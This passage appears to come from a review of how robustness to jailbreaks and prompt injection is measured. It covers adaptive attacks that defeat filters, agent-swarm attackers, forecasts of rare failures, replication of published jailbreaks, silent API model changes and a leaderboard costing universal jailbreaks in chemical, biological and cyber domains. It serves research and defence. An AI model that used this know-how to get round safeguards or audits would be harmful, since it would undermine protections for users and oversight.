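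### Whether the ranking of defences changes

If adaptive attacks raised every defence's ASR by the same amount, a fixed test would still identify the best one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the data to check this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They applied seven of the same defences to two small open models and attacked each combination with five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. For each defence, they took the highest ASR reached by any attack of each type. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these highest rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

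The results for Qwen3-4B show that the increase was very uneven:

| Defence | Fixed attacks, average ASR | Adaptive attacks, average ASR | Fixed attacks, highest ASR | Adaptive attacks, highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
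| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 52.5% |

By average ASR, PIGuard was the best of the seven defences against fixed attacks and the worst against adaptive ones, where it did no better than no defence. The same reversal occurred on Llama 3.1 8B. A company that chose its filter from the fixed results would have picked the one that helped least against an attacker who adapts. Prompt Sandwiching was mediocre against fixed attacks, but its average ASR barely changed under adaptive ones, so it moved up to second place. MetaSecAlign's ranking was more stable, at first or second on all four measures. PIGuard's fall was smaller by highest ASR, from second place to joint fourth.

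The design makes the exact size of the gap uncertain. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks on only 40 because of the cost. They chose cases where fixed attacks had succeeded against the undefended model. The highest ASR against the undefended model also rose by 11 points, although there was no defence to adapt to. Perhaps as much as half of the average 20-point gap therefore comes from easier cases or generally stronger attacks. These factors can hardly explain PIGuard's 44-point rise. Each of the 40 cases is worth 2.5 points, so the order of MetaSecAlign, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON in the last column could easily be due to chance.

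The adaptive attackers also failed the kind of check that researchers developed for images. All 40 cases had a known weakness, but the best adaptive attack on the undefended Qwen3-4B succeeded on only 57.5% of them, missing 17 weaknesses that simpler attacks had already found. The highest success rates He and colleagues reported were 25% against MetaSecAlign and 27.5% against Prompt Sandwiching, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% and over 95%. The two teams used different models and cases, but He and colleagues probably still overstate how well these defences resist a strong attacker.

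The same doubt applies to their paper's new defence. On Qwen3-4B, the same adaptive attackers had a success rate of 2.9% on average and 7.5% at most against it, much lower than against the other seven defences. But those attackers missed many known weaknesses, and many defences have failed when someone else tested them, so an independent test would be more useful than a larger run of the same test.

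*AutoDojo* notes that rewording an attack doesn't help against CaMeL and ROPE, because these defences track where information comes from and limit what untrusted text can influence. That protection depends on someone having written the limits correctly for each task. More varied tests would also help, because *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

### How much effort to allow the attacker

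Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. A company could fairly object that most real attackers have limited money and patience, and that a commercial provider can ban their accounts. A defence that turns an hour's work into a month's may prevent most of the harm even if somebody could eventually break it.

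Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The competition they ran also weakens the objection, because its participants were people typing into a web page. But neither side gives companies a number they can use. To produce one, an evaluator has to state the attacker's budget and vary it.

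Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, did this at Google DeepMind. They built 100 simulated tasks in which the attacker tries to make an AI agent take an unrelated action, and used other AI models as the attackers. Each attacker worked as a group of 16 agents, with up to 320 attempts per task. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded:

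| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

The attacker's skill and the number of attempts both strongly affected the scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash looked fairly robust against the weaker attacker, but the stronger attacker succeeded on at least 90% of tasks when given 320 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon was clearly the most robust model at every budget, so the choice of attacker here affected the scores much more than the ranking.

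Three weaker Gemini models failed on every task when they attacked Argon with 150 attempts, which gives an upper limit of about 3% on their success rate by the 3/n rule. Argon succeeded on 13% of tasks when it attacked itself with the same number of attempts.

A budget per task can also fail to account for what an attacker learns from one task to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded on 66% of tasks within 150 attempts when it began each task with the same prepared set of strategies. It succeeded on 95% when it began with no strategies but could add them after each success. An evaluation that resets the attacker before every task may therefore understate what a persistent attacker can do.

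Kurakin and colleagues measured success by checking whether the agent took the exact action the attacker wanted, which avoids most of the problems with judges. They made the actions harmless so that a model could not do well just by recognising danger. Real attacks with harmful goals might therefore succeed less often. They also switched off Google's filters, so the results apply to the models rather than the complete product. In a small separate test on AgentDojo with those protections on, their attacker succeeded on 6 of 80 cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. That test used a different attacking model, tasks and budget, so the low rate does not show how much the protections helped.

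### Predicting rare failures from a small sample

Varying the budget is expensive, and a company with millions of users cannot test as many requests as it will receive. Some researchers therefore try to predict rare failures from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, start from the fact that a prompt that fails once may still succeed occasionally. They estimate each prompt's probability of success, p, and study how the highest p grows with the number of prompts n. In their data it roughly follows

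−ln(highest p) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k come from fitting the ten highest values in the small sample. Statistical theory about extreme values, which engineers also use for floods, gives some reason to expect this shape.

Suppose the best of 1,000 prompts has a success rate p of 0.1%, so −ln p is 6.9, and suppose −ln p shrinks by a factor of 2.7 for every tenfold increase in prompts. It falls to about 2.6 for 10,000 prompts and 0.95 for 100,000. The best prompt should then work about 8% of the time among 10,000 prompts and about 39% of the time among 100,000. Even if a tester sees 1,000 prompts fail, a larger batch may contain a reliable attack.

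Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors were evidently much larger. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method, and an underestimate makes a system look safer than it is.

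Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is unlike a real attack. In a smaller, more realistic test, the team sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key information anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time. This accuracy makes the method useful as a warning, but too unreliable to be the sole basis for releasing a model.

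Other forecasts concern repeated attempts at the same requests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fits a similar curve to the share of requests that an attacker has broken after N tries:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

From 1,000 tries, the curve predicted the ASR after 7,200 tries with an error of 6.3% for image attacks and 2.5% for audio attacks. It consistently underestimated the ASR of the models that turned out to be most vulnerable. The distribution of success probabilities that Feng and colleagues assume would produce approximately this kind of curve when N is large.

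*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the ASR follows a clean curve of this kind. Earlier work had found that at very large N the remaining failures disappear faster than the curve predicts, and had treated this as a change in the underlying law. *Escaping Alignment* finds it consistent with the simpler explanation that the lists of requests are short. Any finite list has a hardest request, and if that request has some chance of succeeding, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on every request in the list. In the real world there may always be a harder request. A forecast for very large N can therefore depend on the length of the test list as well as on the system.

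None of these curves can account for a new kind of attack, because the sample contains no data on it. For example, a curve fitted to the weaker attackers in Google's experiment could not have predicted Argon's results. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied attackers who do not adapt and assumed that future prompts would resemble past ones.

They also point out that searching for the best attack instead may find a failure so unusual that it would never come up in practice. This is a good reason to prefer forecasts when the concern is accidents, where users run into failures by chance. It is a weaker reason when the concern is deliberate attacks, because an attacker can run the same search and share the result.

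## Repeating a test: published results and changing systems

Suppose a team reports that its attack succeeds on 60% of requests to a commercial chatbot. Another team could rerun the test with the original code and the same requests, or write its own code from the published description. It could also use different attacks and a different judge to see whether the chatbot still looks weak.

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. A faulty scoring program gives the same wrong answer on every rerun. A careful rebuild can fail to reproduce the published figure because the paper left out a setting. A conclusion can also hold when the measurements differ. Nasr and colleagues and He and colleagues measured very different success rates against some of the same defences, but both teams found that fixed attacks made most defences look better than they were. For closed systems, this kind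 of agreement may be the best outsiders can get, because nobody can rerun a test on a system that has changed.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wrote in *JailbreakBench* that many studies could not be reproduced because researchers withheld the attack prompts, kept the code closed or tested APIs that kept changing. They set up a public archive of attack prompts, each stored with the system's reply, the verdict and the number of queries. They also published 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless counterparts and a standard judge. The models and attacks in the archive are now old, but later tools have copied the practice of storing the evidence with the result.

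### Rebuilding 30 attacks from their papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks but had only the paper for the other eight. The team then tested each attack with the same requests, target model and judge as the original study, as far as feasible. In three cases, people had judged the original replies, and the team used a language model instead.

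On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but differences in opposite directions cancel out in that average. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 5.7 points, or 5.9 after correcting three printed differences that don't match the success rates beside them. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, while six differed by more than 10. The largest differences were 16 points below the published rate and 20 points above it.

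The procedure also pushed the average up. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix the code. Nobody did this for attacks that scored above their published rates. Without the repairs, the average would have been between one and two points below the published rates. The difference is small, but a replication that corrects errors in only one direction is a poor way to check whether published rates are exaggerated.

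Access to the original code made a large difference for complicated attacks. The team rebuilt five attacks with and without it, and the average success rates were 86.3% and 66.5% respectively, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points for two simpler attacks and by almost 49 for the most elaborate one. It mostly supplied details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and what to do with an unusable reply.

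The 20-point overshoot came partly from retrying failed attempts more persistently than the original had. The 16-point undershoot remained even though the core of the code matched the original. Fang and colleagues suspect that message formatting and limits on reply length caused it, but the developer may also have changed the model. All 30 targets were closed models, and some of the original results were about two years old. A change in that time could have made a perfect rebuild miss the published rate or let a flawed one match it by chance.

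Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge for each. The most robust model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The average success rate against it was 9%, and half the attacks never worked, but one succeeded on 82% of requests. The average against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. A team that tried to confirm either model's robustness with a single attack could therefore have found it robust or highly vulnerable, depending on the attack.

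### Small choices in the set-up

Open models cannot change without notice, so tests on them show how much results vary for other reasons. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one well-known attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several set-ups a competent researcher might choose. The system prompt in the last row is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

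| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| Message format recommended by Meta | 77% |
| Message format from a popular software library | 85% |
| Meta's format, with the model compressed to use less memory | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Chance adds more variation. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%, even if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Beyer and colleagues found studies that used only 40 or 50 requests, and many studies do not explain how they chose their requests. Two teams that each pick 50 requests from the same list may get noticeably different rates even if neither makes a mistake.

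Some differences do come from mistakes in the attack programs. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, contains corrected versions of 12 attacks. Earlier programs worked directly with tokens, while real interfaces accept only text, so they sometimes tried candidate attacks that no user could send. A stricter check removed only about 2% more candidates, but it affected 94% of 3,000 runs. This check and other corrections to token handling raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models, so a defence tested with the faulty programs would have looked stronger than it was.

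Programs usually process several requests in one batch to save time, which can change the order of the calculations and slightly alter their results. With Llama 3.1 8B, batched replies matched the reply to the same request processed alone only 19% of the time using standard software, and 71% of the time using the toolbox's own method. Some message formats also insert the current date, so the prompt changes slightly from day to day.

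Judges are also hard to keep the same. The toolbox's package of 13 judges from earlier studies warns users who change a judge's original configuration, for example by giving its instructions to a different language model. When Chao and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the judging instructions from an earlier study, it often refused to judge, and they had to write new ones. Schwinn and colleagues add that a proprietary judge may change over time. Rerunning a 2024 test with the "same" commercial judge may therefore produce a different rate from identical replies. An open judge avoids this problem if the team records the exact version and instructions.

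### An attack that works half the time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, used an attack with a published success rate of 80% and got a prompt that worked only five times out of ten. They argue that published rates are systematically inflated.

But the 80% is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded against a closed model, and the 50% is one prompt's success rate against an open model. Both figures could be correct even for the same model, because attacks often try many prompts and keep one that works. An attacker with 100 prompts that each work 2% of the time will probably get at least one success, but the winning prompt will still work only 2% of the time when sent again. To check the attack's success rate, a team has to repeat the whole search.

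Monteuuis and colleagues then tested four attacks on five open models. They asked the judge for ten verdicts and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with asking once, and the rate for one of the strongest attacks fell from 96% to 80%. When they set the judge to give the same verdict every time, the drop disappeared. The drop therefore came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts and is not evidence that the attacks stopped working.

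The ten-verdict rule is also very strict. A judge that recognises a harmful reply 97% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 74% of the time. With the judge's randomness turned up, one attack's success rate fell from 86% to 32%. Such a rule should lower the rate, although the paper's introduction calls the effect inflation. At least some of the tests used only ten prompts, so each prompt was worth 10 percentage points. The attacks ranked in the same order however many verdicts the team required, which suggests that rankings may be easier to repeat than rates.

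### Systems that change behind the interface

Commercial systems are also harder to retest because they can change between runs. Sometimes a provider retires a model but still accepts requests under its name. In January 2026, for example, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. Together AI recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a researcher rerunning an old script could easily have missed it.

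Other changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. The same year, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions. An evaluation during one of these periods would have measured a system that its developer did not intend to offer.

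Replies also vary when nobody has changed anything. Most services are designed to choose words with some randomness. Turning off this randomness does not make replies fully repeatable, because a server processes each request alongside other customers' requests, and successive requests may go to different chips.

Resellers are another source of uncertainty because they may not supply the model they advertise. Researchers sometimes use them when they cannot get or afford official access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services and found 187 research papers that used them. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) from three of the services, comparing each endpoint's replies to set questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial where the researchers knew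 which model each endpoint served, this method wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time, so false alarms should account for fewer than one of the 11.

### Comparing two samples of replies

Replies vary by chance, so one unusual reply does not show that a system has changed. A tester needs to know whether two collections of replies differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this that needs only the text of the replies.

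Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot changed between March and June. In March the tester chooses 25 prompts, fixes all the available settings, sends each prompt ten times and stores the 250 replies. In June the tester repeats the process with the same prompts and settings.

The next step is to score how similar two replies to the same prompt are. The score that worked best for Gao and colleagues was simply the number of positions at which both replies have the same token. Let W₁ be the average similarity between two March replies, W₂ the average between two June replies, and B the average between a March reply and a June reply. The distance between the months is

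D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

If the system has not changed, a March reply should resemble a June reply about as much as it resembles another March reply, and D should be close to zero. If instead W₁ is 12, W₂ is 11 and B is 10, then D is 3.

To find out whether 3 is unusually large, the tester randomly shuffles the labels "March" and "June" among all the replies and calculates D again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large D tends to be when the labels are unrelated to the replies. If only four shuffles produce a distance of 3 or more, the p-value is 0.4%. A tester who had set a limit of 5% in advance would conclude that the March and June replies come from different distributions.

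The 5% limit is also the false alarm rate. Someone who ran this test every day for a year on an unchanged system would get about 18 false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter limit.

In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test's median detection rate for compressed or watermarked models was 77.4% across cases. It always detected a switch to a model from another family, but detected switches between related Llama models only about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11, some of which differed from the genuine model as much as an entirely different model would.

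Meta publishes the Llama models, so Gao and colleagues could run the genuine version for comparison. Nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can do this. An outside tester can compare results from March and June, but cannot find out whether the company was serving the advertised model in March.

The test is also more reliable in some cases than in others. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, applied it to compressed versions of smaller models and detected them less than 20% of the time. They also describe how a dishonest provider could evade such tests, for example by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. Special hardware that certifies which model it is running would be harder to evade, but the provider would have to install it.

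### What continuous monitoring costs and finds

Comparing whole replies every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a much cheaper signal, the probabilities that some APIs report for the model's most likely next tokens. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these probabilities. They then apply the same kind of shuffling test to the averages.

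To compare methods, the team made hundreds of slightly altered versions of five open models. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly checks at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole replies | 0.67 | $146 |
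| Asking 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Tracking probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method can detect changes in a model without using reported probabilities, which were available from only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. For most short prompts, one first word is far more likely than any other, so with randomness turned down the model nearly always chooses it. For a few prompts, two words are almost tied, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method is to find such prompts by trial and error and send them again later. If one of the tied words no longer appears, the model has probably changed. The method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. Comparing whole replies with randomness turned down reached 0.88 but cost $67.

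Both teams also monitored real services. The 2025 study followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models hosted by various companies. It found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The 2026 study found eight changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. The team chose inexpensive endpoints, so the results provide little evidence about the leading commercial models.

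The companies have confirmed almost none of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about suspected changes in 2025. Two did not reply, and two refused to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. Of the eight changes in the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues could directly match only one, Together AI's redirected Mistral model, to a public record.

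Tests for outright substitution can do better because models often differ a lot from one another. *KBF* (2026) reports that its method caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints. With only 16 honest endpoints, however, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

A provider that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to detect, and routers do this in many legitimate products. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a method that works better on such mixtures. For each prompt, it ranks one reply from the service among several replies from a trusted copy of the model. If both are the same model, every rank should be equally likely. This again requires a trusted copy, which outsiders lack for closed models.

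### Detecting a change is not attribution

None of these tests shows which component changed. A shift in the replies could come from retraining, a new system prompt, compression or different chips. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) do not try to separate these causes, reasoning that any of them could affect someone's results.

For robustness, the more serious problem is that a test built on harmless prompts can miss the safeguards entirely, because no sensible filter would block a prompt like the letter "x". If a developer replaced its input filter but left the model alone, the probabilities would stay the same, while the attack success rate might fall by half. Anthropic's update to its biology classifier in August 2026 was a change of this kind.

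Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of prompts matters. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check, although one was noticeably further from the official version than expected. A comparison of replies found no significant difference on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it found differences for all three resellers on two lists of harmful requests. One attack received a harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 on the resellers' versions. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. A researcher who used a reseller after checking the model's identity and mathematics would still have published a misleading result about its safety.

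A tester who cares about safeguards should therefore also resend a fixed set of borderline requests and count the refusals. Suppose the system refuses 60 of 200 such requests in March and 90 in June. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. If the replies to harmless prompts have not changed, a new filter is a reasonable guess. But the developer may have trained the model to refuse more, or the system may have become stricter because the tester's account had sent so many suspicious requests. If the provider supplies block codes, they would help distinguish these explanations.

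### What a repeatable evaluation should record

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from details that cost almost nothing to write down. The following records would let a second team repeat a test as closely as the system allows:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot, provider, and date and time of every run | A name can outlive the model it referred to, and a reseller may supply another model |
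| Interface and settings, including randomness, reasoning effort and length limits | Products built on one model can have different safeguards |
| System prompt, word for word | Leaving it out cut one success rate from 77% to 47% |
| Tools and any checks added by the application | They change what an attack can achieve and what can block it |
| Account type, permissions and history | Systems may treat vetted or suspicious accounts differently |
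| The requests and how the team chose them | Small samples from the same list can give different rates |
| Attack budget in tries, money, computing and working hours | The cost of finding an attack differs from the cost of using it again |
| Counting rule | One success in ten tries and ten in ten are different results |
| Judge's version, instructions and settings, with error rates for each system | The same replies can receive different verdicts |
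| Full transcripts, including failures, block codes and the name of any substitute model | Others can judge the replies again |

The transcripts are probably the most valuable item, because researchers can still analyze them after a company retires the system and nobody can attack it again. Unlike a success rate alone, transcripts let anyone who has them apply a better judge, change the counting rule or look for signs that a filter stopped the attack.

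A team should also run part of its test twice on the same day. If the two runs differ by 6 points, a difference of 6 points a year later is weak evidence that the system has changed. The repeat takes little effort compared with the original search for attacks, and it measures the noise, which later researchers cannot do once the system is no longer available.

Few individual researchers can afford to monitor every system they might later want to test. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes from the linguistic features of replies, proposes community observatories that would regularly collect and share replies. Researchers could use these replies to check whether a system had changed between two published evaluations, even if neither team had tested for changes.

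### Publishing attacks without spreading them

Publishing transcripts of successful attacks helps other researchers, but it also gives criminals working attacks. The developer can then block the exact prompts that were published, as may have happened with the attacks of 2023. If a second team reruns those prompts after such a fix, they will fail. That failure doesn't refute the original result or show that the system resists similar attacks. Quick fixes protect users, so developers should not delay them for the sake of a cleaner experiment.

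Chao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that researchers were reluctant to release attack prompts. They published theirs anyway, partly because developers could use them to train more robust models. Others describe the method but withhold the prompts and code. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that withholding them now offers limited protection. The eight attacks that their agents rebuilt from the papers alone averaged only about 4.5 points below the published rates. Withholding code may still hinder criminals who want to use more complicated attacks, but it hinders replication just as much.

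As a compromise, researchers could deposit their prompts and transcripts in a sealed archive, which would release them after a delay or only to approved people. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Readers would still have to trust the original team's account until someone opened the archive.

Trusted re-testers, such as a government institute or another laboratory, could check the result much sooner. They could receive the attacks at the same time as the developer and rerun them before the fix, ideally from a separate account and with their own judge. If the developer kept a copy of the old system, they could also rerun the attacks on that copy after the fix. But a developer would trust few organisations with dangerous attacks, and some of those may depend on the developer for access.

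The remaining option is to demonstrate the attack on an open reference system, such as the one McKenzie and colleagues built from open models and filters. Anyone could then repeat the experiment, and the system would stay the same as long as people kept the files. Some risk of misuse would remain, because attacks developed on open models sometimes work on commercial ones, as Zou and colleagues found in 2023.

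Schwinn and colleagues go further and argue that academic researchers should generally favour open models over the newest commercial ones. Universities cannot match the companies' computing budgets, but they can produce reliable findings that the companies then apply at scale. Even small open models are still hard to defend, so they leave plenty to study. The group also wants reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code, and it supports shared leaderboards where everyone uses the same tests.

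They also give arguments against their own proposal. Real attackers face filters and account monitoring as well as a model, so research on simplified targets may overlook weaknesses in how the parts interact. Open models may also always lag behind commercial ones. Fang and colleagues' experiment shows the risk of testing only open models. One attack never worked on OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B but succeeded on 94% of requests to the company's closed GPT-5.1.

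Open models are therefore better for testing whether a method of attack, defence or measurement works at all, but claims about a commercial product need tests of that product. For product tests, Schwinn and colleagues suggest research APIs that keep a fixed version available for a guaranteed period. Robustness results would be repeatable only if such an API also preserved the filters, router and system prompt, and treated every approved tester's account the same way.

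## Outside tests of deployed systems

Outside organisations have to test a commercial system in whatever form its developer offers at the time, so their results are harder to repeat than those of laboratory experiments, but they apply to the products people use. In the summer of 2026 FAR.AI, the research organisation that helped build the open replica described earlier, ran the same attacks on systems from four companies. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the companies' newest systems and none for the other two.

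### The same attacks on four companies' systems

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of tests through the companies' APIs. In the week of June 29, the team attacked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3. In the week of July 13, it attacked three newer releases: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5.

The attacks combined 67 techniques, most of which the team had adapted from public sources. The team drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500. The red-teamer relied on general experience and did not tailor the attacks to any one system. None of the 1,500 attacks changed in response to a system's replies, so they are a fixed attack set, though an unusually large one.

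The 360 harmful goals covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 goals for each. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful intention. The team sent every request ten times without any attack, a comparison that many studies leave out. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 plain requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

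An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in at least one domain. Trying every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 conversations per system, so the team screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight goals per domain and kept it in a domain if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals, and tested those that worked on at least half of them on all 72. Screening saved a lot of money and probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on 75% of goals would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

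| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had none, so the test cannot show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer systems are more robust than the ones before them.

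On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. An average over attacks therefore depends heavily on how the attacks are chosen. Across the ten combinations of these two systems and the five domains, however, the random and expert success rates had nearly the same rank order (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order). This is some evidence that average results can predict how a system fares against a better attacker. But both searches used the same 67 techniques, so the correlation is only weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

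Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible, by the 3/n rule, with up to 0.3% of all the combinations being universal jailbreaks, or 300,000 out of 100 million. A system with a zero may also have given some harmful answers. An attack that worked on 50 of the 72 biological goals would not count as universal, but it would be good enough for an attacker who wanted one of those 50 answers.

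### How far to trust the judges

Three automated judges, all running on a small OpenAI model, scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three. The team compared the judges' verdicts with its own red-teamers' hand labels for 600 replies. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These error rates are probably slightly too low, because they were calculated after a second review that covered only the 84 replies where the judges and red-teamers had disagreed. The review did not check replies where they had agreed but might both have been wrong.

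The misses matter because the 75% threshold is high. If the judges missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 goals would score only about 76% on average. The judges probably missed a smaller share of the strongest attacks' successes, since so many attacks passed on Grok 4.5. Even so, some real universal jailbreaks have probably fallen short of the threshold, so the true counts are likely higher than the published ones.

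The judges' miss rate on well-defended systems is unknown. The hand-labelled sample included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after the review it contained no successful attacks on either that the judges could have missed. Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't affect the comparison between systems. Their evidence comes from two systems that broke easily, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which had similar miss rates of 25% and 23%.

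The judges also did not check whether harmful answers were correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, and they doubt it could explain a gap as large as 385 universal jailbreaks versus none.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The whole search must therefore have cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

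An average like this suits a tester who wants to find as many jailbreaks as possible, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. In simplified notation,

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (n / W) × r

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens every attack with eight attempts, then makes 95 more with the share s that passes. At conventional error rates, the total of 103 attempts is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If a tenth of attacks pass the screen, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack instead of 103.

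The term n / W is the number of attacks the attacker can expect to try, where n is the number of attacks in the test and W is the number of those expected to pass both stages. The last term, r, raises the estimate when the successful attacks resemble one another. If ten jailbreaks are all variations on one idea, the attacker has to find that idea, which takes longer than finding any one of ten unrelated ideas.

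| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

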